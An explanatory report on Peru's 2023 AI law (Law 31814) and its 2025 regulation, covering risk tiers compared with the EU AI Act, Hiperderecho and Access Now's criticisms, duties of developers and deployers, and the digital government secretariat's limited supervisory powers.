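# Carlos Guerrero and Hiperderecho on Peru's 2023 artificial intelligence law (Law 31814)

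## What does Peru's 2023 AI law say, and who at Hiperderecho has analysed it?

Congress passed Law 31814, Peru's general statute on artificial intelligence, in 2023 to promote the use of AI for economic and social development. Two years later the government issued a much longer implementing decree, Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM (the 2025 regulation). These two texts made Peru the first country in Latin America with a legal framework specific to AI, according to *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el Perú* (2026), a report from CELE, a centre for the study of free expression at the University of Palermo in Argentina. Hiperderecho, a Peruvian non-profit that works on human rights in digital settings, has criticised the framework since the government published a first draft of the regulation in May 2024. Carlos Guerrero, a lawyer, has been Hiperderecho's policy director.

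### The text of the law

The Congreso de la República's *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023) consists of a preliminary list of six principles, five articles and one closing provision. The first principle promotes a risk-based approach, which sorts AI uses by likely harm and attaches stricter duties or bans to the more dangerous ones, but Congress supplied no levels or criteria for the sorting. A principle on "plurality of participants" promotes debate on AI policy among individuals, companies and public and private institutions. Another promotes shared rules for the internet, with the state, business and civil society each in its own role. The "digital society" principle lists many things to value or encourage, including trust, connectivity, talent, innovation and digital identity. The fifth principle treats ethics as the basis for working out who is responsible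 for what when people use AI systems, and the sixth concerns privacy.

Most of this wording encourages rather than requires. Only the privacy principle is worded as a prohibition, and it applies to AI itself, which "must not" violate people's privacy. Nobody can fine or sue a technology, and Congress did not name the developer, company or public office that would be responsible for a breach. A person whose privacy was violated would have to rely on other legislation, such as Peru's data protection law.

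The purpose of the law, under Article 1, is to promote the use of AI in the country's digital transformation in order to foster economic and social development. This is to be done in a safe environment that gives priority to the person and to respect for human rights, and that guarantees ethical, sustainable, transparent, replicable and responsible use. The article thus treats human rights as a condition on how the country pursues development, which is the stated goal.

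In article 2, Congress declared that it is in the national interest to promote digital talent and to develop and use AI to improve public services, education, health, justice, public safety, digital security, the economy, inclusion, social programmes, and national security and defence, "as well as" every other economic and social activity. That last phrase means the list excludes nothing. The article also does not distinguish policing, the courts and welfare from other fields, although a bad decision by a machine can harm a person far more there than in, say, retail.

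Access Now and Hiperderecho (2024) point out in *Comentarios al Proyecto de Reglamento de la Ley 31814* that the Superior Court of Lima relied on the declaration in 2023 to set up an AI laboratory. The laboratory was meant to train people in responsible use of AI and to find new solutions to problems in the administration of justice in Lima. Its aims did not include helping judges decide cases or interpret the law.

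In Article 3, Congress defined AI as an emerging general-purpose technology with the potential to improve people's well-being, contribute to sustainable economic activity, increase innovation and productivity, and help respond to key global challenges. Apart from these potential benefits, the definition contains only the phrase "emerging general-purpose technology", which would also have described electricity in 1890 or the internet in 1995. The law defines emerging technologies by listing examples that include AI, so the two definitions are circular. An official could not use them to decide whether software for ranking benefit claims fell under the law.

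The committee in charge of the bill replaced the bill's earlier definition just before the vote, according to the Congreso de la República's substitute text and the statement that accompanied it. It took the new definition from a recommendation of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies that had issued principles on AI. In the same round of changes, the committee accepted Congressman Cueto's proposal to replace a principle of "supervised security" with the present one on risk. The committee's spokesperson called the law a "first step" that would not cover the whole subject.

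The committee also added a separate, more concrete definition of an "AI-based system". This is an electronic-mechanical system that can, for a set of objectives defined by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, and that is designed to operate with different levels of autonomy. An official could at least apply this definition to the benefits software. It is still loose, since a thermostat arguably meets it. It also leaves out the generation of text and images, although ChatGPT had been available for about six months when Congress voted.

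Hiperderecho and the international digital rights organisation Access Now objected to the separate definitions of AI and AI systems in the first draft of the regulation. They argued that AI does not exist apart from the system that carries it, so defining the two separately adds to the confusion. They asked the government to keep only one term, defined as a computational system that can, for a given set of objectives, generate results such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

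The Presidency of the Council of Ministers' *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025) defines AI as a scientific discipline devoted to researching and developing AI-based systems. It defines an AI-based system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This is an improvement on the statute's definition, which lists hopes for AI, and it comes close to the wording of the European Union's AI law. But the decree presents its definitions as a complement to those in the statute, and a decree cannot repeal what Congress has enacted, so Peru has two official accounts of what AI is.

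Article 4 names the Secretaría de Gobierno y Transformación Digital (the digital government secretariat), part of the Presidency of the Council of Ministers, as the national authority responsible for promoting and supervising AI. Under article 5, the secretariat must report to Congress every year on progress with the national digital transformation policy and the national AI strategy. If it identifies a serious threat to national cybersecurity, or a breach of it, it must immediately inform the intelligence committee of Congress. The 2025 regulation later specified that the annual report goes to the congressional committee on science, innovation and technology and is due by the last working day of March.

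The law's five articles ban no use of AI, impose no duty on anyone who builds or uses a system, give no rights to people affected by one, and set no penalties. Congress left the detail to the executive branch, and the closing provision gave it ninety working days after the law took effect to approve a regulation.

### From the vote in Congress to the regulation

Congress approved the bill on 25 May 2023, according to *Congreso de la República aprueba ley* (2023), a note by the Peruvian law firm PRCP. The text PRCP summarised provided for a national centre for high-performance computing, which is not in the final law. President Dina Boluarte signed the law on 4 July, and the official gazette, *El Peruano*, published it on 5 July.

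The government missed the deadline of ninety working days for issuing the regulation, which expired in November 2023. It published a first draft for comment in May 2024 and received responses from public bodies, companies, civil society organisations and citizens. It held a second consultation, through a state online platform, from 25 November to 6 December 2024. The government published the regulation on 9 September 2025, almost two years after the deadline. The regulation has 36 articles, compared with five in the statute. Most of it took effect ninety working days after publication, which works out to 22 January 2026, but a few of its final provisions applied from the day after publication.

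Compliance became compulsory in stages after the rules entered into force. Montezuma (2026), in *Tablero digital 2026*, an opinion column in the business newspaper *Gestión*, gives 10 September 2026 as the first compliance date, covering health, education, justice, security, and economy and finance. Because even these five sectors had to comply only from that date, there is little evidence yet of how the rules work in practice.

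The law may still change. In December 2025, congresswoman Jhakeline Ugarte introduced a bill to amend one line of article 4, which requires the secretariat to promote a collaborative AI "ecosystem". Under the bill, the ecosystem would also have to be progressive and protective of rights, and the executive would have sixty days to adapt the regulation. Borda Gonzales (2026) reviewed the bill for the justice ministry in March 2026, in *Informe Legal N.° 082-2026-JUS/DGDNCR*. As drafted, the amendment only adds a couple of adjectives, and it is hard to see what officials would have to do differently.

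### The European model

Peru's regulation draws heavily on the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, which sets duties for AI systems according to the risk of their use. The Act bans some practices, such as the untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras to build facial recognition databases and, with narrow exceptions, the inference of emotions at work or in schools. It allows organisations to build and use systems for high-risk purposes if they meet strict requirements. These uses are in fields such as employment, education, social services and the administration of justice, and CELE notes that the Act specifies them by subsector and type of decision. Some lower-risk systems, including chatbots, must meet transparency requirements, and most others face few new duties or none. The Act also sets different duties for providers and deployers. A provider,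 which develops a system and puts it on the market, has to manage its risks, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it conforms to the rules before selling it. A deployer, which uses the system for anything other than personal activities, has to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. Some deployers, mainly public bodies, must first assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. The version adopted in 2024 allowed six months before the bans applied and two years before most of the high-risk duties did.

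Law 31814 has none of these provisions. The government added them through the regulation, unevenly at first. Access Now and Hiperderecho observed that the first draft used the EU AI Act's definition of a deployer ("implementador") but defined none of the other actors, so duties belonging to designers and developers fell on whoever used the system. They asked the government to also define developers, importers and distributors and to give each its own obligations. Like this comment, the documented criticism deals far more with the regulation, which contains the operative rules, than with the statute.

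### Hiperderecho and Carlos Guerrero

Hiperderecho dates from 2012, and its staff are lawyers and technology specialists. In *La Voz de la Internet Peruana* (2017), it describes its purpose as research, public understanding and the defence of rights and freedoms in digital environments, and lists freedom of expression, copyright, privacy and cybercrime among the debates it had joined by then. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, Hiperderecho has also led the Peruvian edition of *¿Quién defiende tus datos?* ("Who defends your data?"), a series that rates internet providers on how they treat their customers' privacy, since 2015. Hiperderecho took up AI policy as an extension of this work on privacy and state power over data.

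Guerrero belongs to the earlier part of that history. Necessary and Proportionate's *Carlos Guerrero*, an undated profile on the website of a set of human rights principles for communications surveillance, describes him as Hiperderecho's policy director since 2014, with a law degree from the National University of San Marcos and postgraduate studies in internet governance. The title of his 17 May 2017 article on an online survey of LGBTI people warned that the survey put everyone at risk. Hiperderecho's *Carta sobre PL Seguridad Informática y Represión de los Delitos Informáticos* (2020), a letter about a bill on computer security and cybercrime, cites the article.

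It is unclear whether Guerrero still held the post when Congress passed Law 31814, because no dated record places him there in 2023. The executive director by then was Dilmar Villena Fernández Baca, who took over in January 2022 according to his CV. There is no known interview, article or post on the law by Guerrero, under that name or as Carlos Guerrero Argote. The documented analysis comes from Hiperderecho as an institution and from two of its writers, Lucía León Pacheco and Rubiela Gaspar Clavo.

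As an organisation, Hiperderecho commented on the first draft of the regulation in a joint submission with Access Now dated 31 May 2024 (the 2024 comments). The submission goes through the draft almost article by article and often proposes replacement wording, so readers can check many of its requests against what the government later adopted. León Pacheco and Gaspar Clavo (2025) signed a study of AI in Peru's courts, one of the fields that Congress had declared of national interest. The study, *¿Hacia dónde vamos con la justicIA?*, presents the results of a project that ran from 2024 to 2025 with money from the Latin American organisation Derechos Digitales. They later published an updated edition.

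## How does the law treat risk, and how does it compare with the EU AI Act?

Law 31814 addresses risk in only one sentence, a principle that "promotes" a risk-based approach. Congress titled this principle "risk-based security standards" but attached no standards, tiers, duties or penalties to it.

The principle it replaced, "supervised security", was more demanding. It obliged the state to prioritize data security in public and public-private computing, and to answer for it. Business groups told Congress this was unjustified state interference, according to Gaspar Clavo, who wrote the regulation chapter of her study with León Pacheco. Hiperderecho also wrote to Congress, uninvited, to ask for principles in line with UNESCO's and to warn that the bill left out the risks to human rights. Gaspar Clavo thinks the new principle was an improvement because it is the law's only reference to a model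 of legal responsibility. But she doubts that it counts as a principle, since it seems to refer to a classification system and gives officials little help in applying other rules.

The committee's spokesperson, who presented the law as a first step, argued that a risk-based approach would let later regulations fit the technology and the context of its use. This is a reasonable way to write a framework law, provided the regulations follow. Smart and Montori, two fellows at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights, observe that some Peruvian bills may be deliberately broad so that the executive can fill in the details, and that a late regulation can reduce such a law to a declaration of national interest. This is roughly what happened with Law 31814, because Peru had no rules on risk for two and a half years, until the regulation took effect.

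### From ethical declarations to European tiers

Gaspar Clavo places the regulation within a wider change in Peruvian policy. From 2020 the state dealt with AI one subject at a time. The executive began with mild provisions on ethical use in digital government. In 2022 Congress gave consumers the right to ask for service from a person instead of a chatbot, and in 2023 the executive amended the criminal code's rules on extortion to allow the use of AI in investigations. Law 31814 was still mainly declaratory. After the European Union adopted its Act in 2024, Peruvian drafters moved from UNESCO's ethical approach to risk classes and legal responsibility, both in the two drafts of the regulation and in three bills to repeal and replace Law 31814.

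The executive had to attach European risk classes to a law about promoting AI and ethical principles, and she compares the mixture to Frankenstein. She also argues that the drafters copied European worries that do not fit Peru, such as software that reads emotions in schools and workplaces, and neglected local problems. By her count, 45% of the AI bills filed in 2024 offered AI as a solution to extortion, organised crime or gender violence, with no minimum safeguards for rights. Smart and Montori found 17 AI bills in Peru by January 2025, more than in any other Latin American country. Like her, they thought that the bills' drafters relied on foreign models and ignored local problems, in this case discriminatory policing and weak institutions.

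The copying was also incomplete, as a comparison of the tiers makes clear.

| Text | Banned | Allowed under strict duties | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law 31814 (2023) | No tier | No tier | No tier |
| First draft (May 2024) | Unacceptable risk, with a list of uses | High risk, with a list of uses | Medium and low risk, with no list, criteria or duties |
| 2025 regulation | Improper use, with a list of uses | High risk, with a list of uses and a general clause | Acceptable risk: any use outside the two lists, under general duties only |
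| EU AI Act (2024) | Prohibited practices, with a list | High risk, with detailed lists | Transparency duties for some systems, such as chatbots; few or no duties for most |

In their 2024 comments, Access Now and Hiperderecho objected that the government's first draft named four levels of risk but described only the top two, so nobody could tell which systems were medium or low risk, or what either classification would entail. They also asked for general criteria so that officials could classify systems the drafters had not foreseen.

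The government solved the first problem in the 2025 regulation by merging the two lower tiers, so whatever is not on the banned or high-risk list counts as acceptable risk. But a spam filter and a customer service chatbot now have the same status. In the EU, the company behind the chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Peru's nearest equivalent, a duty to inform users in advance, covers only high-risk systems. Private developers and deployers of acceptable-risk systems must still comply with data protection law, adopt internal policies on security and transparency, and educate their staff.

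Access Now and Hiperderecho got some of what they wanted on the criteria. The high-risk list ends with a general clause covering any use that meets two conditions. The use must endanger life, physical safety, freedom, dignity or fundamental rights, and it must also be either very likely to produce stigma, discrimination or cultural bias, or very hard for people to supervise. The clause extends the regulation to systems nobody has thought of yet, but it makes it harder to tell which uses are high-risk. CELE already considers the Peruvian categories so broad that firms may not know whether the stricter requirements apply to them. Developers and deployers who are unsure can consult the digital government secretariat, though they don't have to.

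The EU AI Act also sets separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, but the Peruvian regulation has no equivalent duties.

### Who has to comply, and by when

The first draft took its definition of a deployer from the EU AI Act and excluded only "personal activities", a term the government did not define. Access Now and Hiperderecho argued that this failed to separate the organisation that runs a system from the person who merely uses it. A freelance translator who pastes a contract into a chatbot would seem to be a deployer. This matters little in Europe, where deployers of low-risk systems have few duties, but the Peruvian draft made deployers responsible even for reducing bias in algorithms and databases. The government also sometimes used "provider" as a synonym for deployer, and it mentioned importers and distributors without defining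 them.

The 2025 regulation has better definitions. A developer designs, programs or trains a system, a deployer integrates it or puts it to use in a production or operating process, and a user is a natural person who interacts with it afterward. The regulation still leaves out importers and distributors. Its bigger weakness is that it defines developers and deployers separately but gives both the same list of private-sector duties, addressed to "the developer or deployer". If a clinic in Lima buys diagnostic software from a foreign company, each could say the other should keep the required record of how the algorithm works.

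Whether the rules covered private companies took longer to settle. In the first draft, "the private sector" appeared in the last item of the article on scope, next to civil society, citizens and academia. Access Now and Hiperderecho wanted an explicit reference to companies. They reasoned that if the rules depend on how dangerous a use is, they should apply whether a ministry or a company runs the system. Gaspar Clavo reports that the secretariat took different public positions on this. In the second draft, the government tied accountability to the mechanisms of public administration, which she read as a possible retreat from regulating companies.

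The final version covers companies and gives them their own chapter of duties, but it is not fully clear which companies are included. The article on scope refers to private organisations that "form part of" the national digital transformation system, without specifying which ones do. Companies' duties are also lighter than the state's. For example, public bodies must assess the impact of a high-risk system in advance, while for companies this is voluntary. A bill published by the Congreso de la República would amend Law 31814 itself to add a framework for AI in private business.

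The decree does not support CELE's opposite worry that the transparency duties fall mainly on private actors and that the state escapes equivalent ones. Its definitions of developer and deployer include public entities, and the government set deadlines for those entities to comply with the same transparency article.

The first draft could have burdened small firms because it required deployers to have a diverse, multidisciplinary team and was written for deployers with both senior management and an operating team. Access Now and Hiperderecho asked for duties that varied with the type and size of the firm. They pointed to the EU AI Act, which gives small firms priority access to sandboxes (controlled settings for testing a system), their own communication channels, and lower fees for proving that a system conforms to the rules. In 2025 the government responded with sandbox access, trade fairs,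 help with finance and extra time, but it did not reduce the duties themselves.

The extra time is part of a phased timetable, which answers another of their objections. The first draft had no deadlines for adapting systems already in use, although Peru had phased in other digital reforms, such as electronic court files. The Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros set these periods in the 2025 regulation, counted from the day after publication:

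| Period | Private uses of AI | Public bodies | Small private firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Health, education, justice, security, economy and finance | The three branches of government and autonomous constitutional bodies | – |
| Two years | Transport, commerce and labour | Regional governments, public universities, state companies, social health insurance | Small firms |
| Three years | Production, agriculture, energy and mining | Municipalities of types A to C | Microfirms |
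| Four years | All other uses | – | – |
| Optional | – | Municipalities of types D to G | – |

The timetable applies to the transparency article and the specific duties of public bodies and companies. It does not cover the bans, so they applied from January 2026. Read literally, the timetable gives a small company that supplies software to mines two years to comply and a large mining company three, even though it was meant to help firms like the small supplier.

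The government did not distinguish between old and new systems, so a model already in service apparently has to comply by the date for its sector. The European rule is more lenient because it exempts most high-risk systems already on the market from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. The European dates have also become less certain since Access Now and Hiperderecho cited them. The bans have applied since February 2025. Under the Act as adopted, most high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit.

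### Should risk decide the rules?

Access Now and Hiperderecho suggested abandoning the risk tiers in favour of a rights-based approach, in which human rights are non-negotiable. They argued that officials who build a policy around risk weigh guarantees of rights against other values, such as innovation, which makes the guarantees negotiable. Exceptions weaken the guarantees further, as when legislators declare a use unacceptable but allow it for national security or migration control, or ban it only where it is likely to cause harm. In the organisations' view, each such condition shows how to avoid the rules, since a government can invoke security and a company can claim that its product hurts nobody.

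The 2025 regulation partly supports this argument. It exempts national defence and security systems if they respect several of its principles, and it bans mass surveillance only where there is no legal basis or the effect on rights is disproportionate. CELE objects that a legal basis is not a sufficient safeguard, because Congress has repeatedly passed surveillance laws whose compatibility with human rights standards is doubtful. Software that decides which families receive social benefits is high-risk wherever it is used, but the regulation's timetable makes the duties to explain it and to have a person supervise it optional in municipalities of types D to G, depending on local resources.

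The argument is less convincing as a case against tiers in general, because legislators can just as easily write a national security exception into a law about rights. Human rights law also involves weighing interests. Under its proportionality test, a measure must have a legitimate aim, there must be no less harmful measure that would do, and the benefit must justify the harm. Gaspar Clavo, who signed the 2024 comments for Hiperderecho, applies this test throughout her 2025 chapter and faults Congress for skipping it. However, while tiers allow any use that isn't on a list, a rights-based law could require whoever wants to use a system to justify it first, and could rule out innovation as a sufficient reason.

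The 2024 comments do not set out such a scheme. Access Now and Hiperderecho asked the government to "explore mechanisms" and accepted that measures to reduce risk were necessary in any case. They also relied on risk when they argued that companies should be covered. If the government kept the tiers, they said, it should complete them.

In *Carta N° 68-2024/DE/COMEXPERU* (2024), the foreign trade association ComexPerú opposed one of the three bills to replace Law 31814. The bill would have required developers to register their systems, have them certified before launch, take out liability insurance and disclose their algorithms for audits. ComexPerú warned that only the largest companies might be able to comply, that the insurance requirement would most hurt start-ups, academic research and open-source projects, and that disclosure would expose trade secrets. It argued that the state should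 regulate conduct, not technologies. The letter predates the first draft by a month, so it does not respond to it.

Access Now and Hiperderecho share ComexPerú's concern for small innovators. But the principle of regulating conduct is a weak objection to risk tiers, because a high-risk list classifies uses and does not restrict the underlying technology. The two approaches differ mainly in timing. ComexPerú would have the law deal with illegal uses case by case, which in practice usually means after the harm has occurred, and people often cannot tell when the use of a model has led to unfair treatment.

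The independent assessments don't settle the dispute. CELE wants Peru to rethink the framework with fundamental rights as the central standard, but most of its specific criticisms are that the Peruvian rules are vaguer or narrower than the European ones, which are also based on risk. It also warns against treating the European law as an absolute model. Smart and Montori see enforceability as the main problem. They found that even drafters who modelled their bills on the EU AI Act rarely turned principles such as non-discrimination into binding obligations, and often assigned them to users instead of developers. They wrote before the regulation existed, but the first draft had much the same fault in its treatment of deployers.

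### An example: a bank's credit-scoring system

Suppose a private bank in Lima buys a model that estimates how likely each loan applicant is to default, and turns down the applicants with the worst scores.

Under Law 31814 alone, the bank has no specific duty and no list of risky uses to check, and a rejected applicant would have to rely on other legislation.

It is less clear how the first draft would have treated the bank's model, because Access Now and Hiperderecho's criticism of the high-risk list discussed the entries on biometrics, courts and crime but did not mention credit. If credit scoring was on the list, the bank would have had to manage the risks, get an independent third party to evaluate its measures, keep the data traceable and put a person in control. It would also have been responsible for reducing bias in a model that another company had built. Otherwise, the model would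 have been classed as medium or low risk, and neither category carried any duties.

The draft's list of unacceptable uses also included rating people's reliability by quantifying their social conduct, if this harmed them and the data came from an unrelated context. A credit score based on repayment history would probably have been allowed, but one based on applicants' social media posts might not have been. Access Now and Hiperderecho wanted to remove the condition about harm and ban any "social credit" record based on people's social or personal characteristics. They did not say that the ban should cover bank lending, but a strict reading of their wording could include an ordinary credit score.

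The 2025 regulation classes AI used for the credit evaluation of individuals as high-risk, except where it is for detecting financial fraud. From 10 September 2026, a private bank that uses such a system must tell applicants in advance what the system does and what kind of decisions it can make. Where a decision affects their human rights, the bank must explain the main factors behind it. It must also keep a record of the data sources and the logic of the algorithm, and have trained staff who can stop or overrule the system. Small lenders and state-owned banks have until September 2027, but state-owned banks must also carry out an impact assessment, which is optional for private banks.

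The list of banned uses includes any rating of people that leads to discriminatory or disproportionate results in violation of their fundamental rights. A credit-scoring model that would otherwise be high-risk is therefore illegal if it discriminates. A private bank might discover that its model is illegal only after months of lending, since it does not have to assess the impact beforehand.

The EU AI Act also classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, with the same exception for fraud detection. But it divides the duties differently, giving the company that built the model those of a provider and the bank those of a deployer. Even a private bank must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses the system, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. If these duties start in December 2027, as the Commission proposed, European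 banks will have had over a year longer to prepare than Peruvian ones.

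## Can the digital government secretariat both promote and supervise AI?

The secretariat has many ways to promote AI, but it supervises mostly by watching, advising and referring cases to other authorities. This division starts with article 4 of Law 31814, which, as Congress passed it, requires the secretariat to "direct, evaluate and supervise" the use of AI and the promotion of its development, to meet national goals for digital transformation and sustainable development. The article lists six things to promote: the adoption of AI, the training of professionals, digital infrastructure, high-quality public data, ethical guidelines and a collaborative "ecosystem". Only the guidelines could restrain anyone, and the secretariat's task is to encourage people to adopt them.

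Congress did not explain how the secretariat should supervise AI. It gave the secretariat no power to inspect a company, demand documents, stop a system or impose a fine. The annual report to Congress covers progress on digital policy, so the secretariat does not have to disclose how many systems it checked or what it found.

The secretariat's place in the state makes supervision harder. It belongs to the Presidency of the Council of Ministers, the prime minister's office, and the systems it oversees include those of the ministries. Under the 2025 regulation, it also runs a national centre that offers public bodies services for designing and training AI systems, so it may have to supervise software that its own staff helped to build.

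### The case for one authority, and the case against

The secretariat was the obvious choice for Congress. Borda Gonzales explains that Peru organises policies that cut across government into "systems", each with a lead body that writes the rules, sets procedures and supervises compliance. The secretariat already led the system for digital transformation, whose rules also cover companies, universities and civil society where applicable, and could issue binding interpretations of the rules on digital government. Borda Gonzales describes these powers without defending the arrangement, but they support a reasonable case for it. Congress gave AI to the office with the most relevant expertise and did not have to create and fund a new agency. The office may also learn how AI systems fail by helping to build them.

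The objection is that an office responsible for spreading AI has a reason to overlook problems that would slow adoption. If a ministry's benefits software wrongly rejects poor families, the secretariat would have to criticise another part of the executive, and perhaps a project it had recommended. A lead body may be good at making ministries' databases work together, but a dispute between a citizen and the state calls for a supervisor that can rule against the government without fearing for its budget or its director's job.

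This objection follows from the text of the law and the regulation. Hiperderecho's 2024 comments do not argue that the secretariat lacks independence or has conflicting tasks, but two of their points come close. In one, Access Now and Hiperderecho asked for the regulation to leave out the courts, because covering them might violate the separation of powers. The government included the judiciary anyway, so an office of the executive now supervises the courts' use of AI, at least on paper.

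The two organisations also argued that sandboxes, or controlled tests, work only if the data protection authority constantly supervises them and intervenes when necessary. In 2025 the government put the secretariat in charge of the sandbox, where it can arrange for firms to be exempt from some rules, and gave the data protection authority no specific role there. Involving that authority would have added a supervisor with a different mandate, though not a fully independent one, because it is part of the justice ministry.

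### Vague powers and a missing register

The 2024 comments are brief on supervision. Under the first draft, the secretariat would "evaluate and supervise" the adoption of AI systems throughout the country. Access Now and Hiperderecho found this vague and asked the government to specify the legal steps the secretariat would take to check that everyone met their obligations.

They had more to say about publicity. The first draft required public bodies to send the secretariat a list of the AI systems they used or developed every quarter. The list would stay on the website of the Presidency of the Council of Ministers and give at least each system's type, its purpose and the person responsible. Access Now and Hiperderecho welcomed this and asked the government to turn the list into a public register, free to use and readable by computers. They also wanted each entry to include:

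- the specific tasks that the public body had delegated to the system
- up-to-date technical documentation, including the data used for training and the data the system needs in order to work
- the security measures in place
- instructions that the general public could understand

A journalist could use such a register to search for every system that affects welfare claims, or to check whether several agencies had bought the same faulty product.

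Like activists, Peru's telecoms regulator, Osiptel, wanted more disclosure. Setting out its position in *Comentarios al proyecto de Reglamento de la Ley de Inteligencia Artificial*, Obregón and Espinoza Chavez (2024) suggested that the secretariat collect the information that deployers had to provide about their systems and make it available to interested parties.

The government instead dropped the quarterly list, and the 2025 regulation contains no public register of state AI systems. Public bodies must include AI projects in their digital government plans, and the secretariat runs a website for information about AI. Public bodies must also publish the source code of AI systems paid for with public money, which in one respect goes further than the 2024 comments. But most people cannot read code, and it does not show which office uses a system or for which decisions.

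Chile's effort to map the algorithms used by its state suggests what Peru may be missing. Danielle Zaror of the University of Chile described the effort at a webinar covered in *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez and Hurtado, 2026). The mapping showed that algorithms were assigning some social benefits without the knowledge of the people affected, who had no way to complain. This led to new ways to appeal and get an explanation. Some agencies had also reported simple automation as AI, which shows a weakness of self-reported lists. Peruvian agencies could easily make the same mistake because the country has two official definitions of AI.

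### Can anyone fine a violator?

The government did more to address the secretariat's vague powers. In the 2025 regulation, the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros specified what the secretariat can do and which authorities handle the rest.

| Authority | Role when something goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Digital government secretariat | Monitors banned and high-risk uses, requests information, sends recommendations and technical alerts, refers cases |
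| Comptroller General | Receives reports about public officials who fail to implement the regulation |
| Data protection authority | Applies the penalties in the data protection law |
| Indecopi, the consumer protection, competition and intellectual property agency | Receives complaints within its field |
| Police cybercrime division | Receives complaints about possible crimes |

Anyone can also report a banned use or a breach of duty through the secretariat's website. If fundamental rights are at stake, the secretariat must forward the information to the competent authority.

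The secretariat cannot fine anybody, though other authorities can under their own laws. If a private school feeds children's medical records into admissions software without a legal basis, the data protection authority can act. If the school only fails to keep the required record of how the software works, it has breached the AI regulation, but it is hard to see who could fine it unless it has also broken another law. The regulation also sets no penalty for ignoring the secretariat's requests for information. Gutiérrez and Hurtado likewise conclude that the secretariat has no power to inspect or sanction the private sector, where they describe supervision as dispersed.

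The government may have had little choice. Obregón and Espinoza Chavez warned in 2024 that a regulation cannot go beyond the law it implements, and that restrictions such as the bans needed a basis in that law. Gianfranco Mejía of the Peruvian University of Applied Sciences, another speaker at the webinar, expects private companies to use this argument to defend themselves once the duties begin to apply. Fines would be even easier to challenge, because the law promotes AI and mentions no penalties. A court might also have struck down many of the stricter rules Hiperderecho wanted in the regulation, because they would have had the same weak basis in the law.

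The EU AI Act itself sets out the supervisors' powers. Each member state must designate at least one market surveillance authority, which must be independent and have enough money and qualified staff. These authorities can demand documentation and order a company to withdraw a system. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although each country decides whether public bodies can be fined. The Act as adopted also provides for a public database of high-risk systems, with a restricted section for areas such as policing and migration.

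The Act does not require a separate agency for AI, and it provides for national authorities to help innovators through sandboxes. Peru is therefore not alone in combining promotion with supervision, but it lacks the legal guarantee of independence and a supervisor with the power to enforce the rules.

### Does the state have the capacity?

After the regulation came out, Hiperderecho's main criticism of supervision was that the state lacks the capacity for it. León Pacheco (2025), in *IA en el Perú*, calls the article on supervision insufficient for the scale of the obligations. Public bodies must now produce and share high-value data and improve the data behind high-risk systems. She argues that the state lacks the technical skills, steady funding and data management to do this, and calls for incentives and sanctions to make compliance viable. The government provided no extra money, so public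 bodies must pay for implementation out of their existing budgets.

Her evidence comes largely from the government's own documents. A draft national strategy on data governance rated the state's data management maturity at an average of 1.88 out of 5 across eight dimensions, on a scale starting at 1. Data quality programmes scored consistently low because institutions lacked formal programmes, common standards and audits. Only 11% of ministries had a data governance officer, according to a 2025 survey of the state's digital assets. This is a serious gap because the regulation relies on these officers to help prevent bias in AI systems.

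By July 2025, 96 of 378 public entities had not created an account on the national open data platform, although the rules on digital government already required them to publish data there. The Presidency of the Council of Ministers, the secretariat's own parent body, did not appear on the platform as an entity. León Pacheco also reviewed seven official indicators for data services in 2024. The state met the target for one, missed it for three and had no result for the other three.

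She could not establish the full extent of the problem because the secretariat had not published the complete results of the 2025 survey. It had processed them, since it sent public bodies their individual results and some figures appeared in the draft AI strategy and the official explanation of the regulation. The supervisor therefore held information about the state's weaknesses that outsiders could not examine, which is one reason a public register matters.

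These figures measure how well the state manages data, not how well the secretariat supervises AI. A ministry might buy a well-tested system despite having poor data, or use excellent data to discriminate. The open data platform is the most relevant evidence because the secretariat already led that policy, and a quarter of the entities had not taken the first step. It is hard to expect them to comply faster with AI duties that are more difficult and cost more.

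### What the secretariat has done since January 2026

The record since the regulation took effect is mixed. The government approved a national data governance strategy for 2026–2030 and then, in April, a national AI strategy for the same period. The secretariat was responsible for drafting both, and both were ready before their September 2026 deadline. León Pacheco had stressed that the regulation would need such policies to work in practice. She had also noted that the draft data strategy proposed an open data law with penalties, which would again depend on Congress.

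The secretariat had 180 working days from the publication of the regulation to approve the ethical guidelines. That period ended around the beginning of June 2026, but Gutiérrez and Hurtado still describe the guidelines as pending in their August report. The sandbox had not been developed either. Mejía attributed part of the difficulty to Peru adopting the law almost three years before the strategy. He said the lack of a strategy had led to disconnected investments, duplication and weak monitoring of AI's effects.

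Gutiérrez and Hurtado report no enforcement cases. Most duties only began to apply in September, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of how the secretariat will treat late or careless organisations. The bans, however, had been in force since January, so they are a better early test of its monitoring.

### What the bills would change

Of three recent proposals, only Jhakeline Ugarte's bill (13553/2025-CR) would amend article 4, and it would change the least. It rewords only the line on the AI ecosystem, the last of the six things the secretariat promotes. The secretariat would gain no new power and no independence. Borda Gonzales found the bill constitutional but poorly justified, because its sponsor had not properly described the problem, analysed the likely effects or examined how the change would fit with existing law. He also recommended considering the secretariat's opinion of the bill.

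The other two would create a register. *Ley que modifica la Ley N° 31814*, which Congresswoman Medina Hermosilla proposed in November 2025, would require companies to register high-risk systems with the Presidency of the Council of Ministers before putting them on the market. Each entry would identify the system, its provider and its purpose. The bill does not specify whether the public could see the register, and it sets no penalty for failing to register. A system that a ministry builds for its own use might not count as being on the market.

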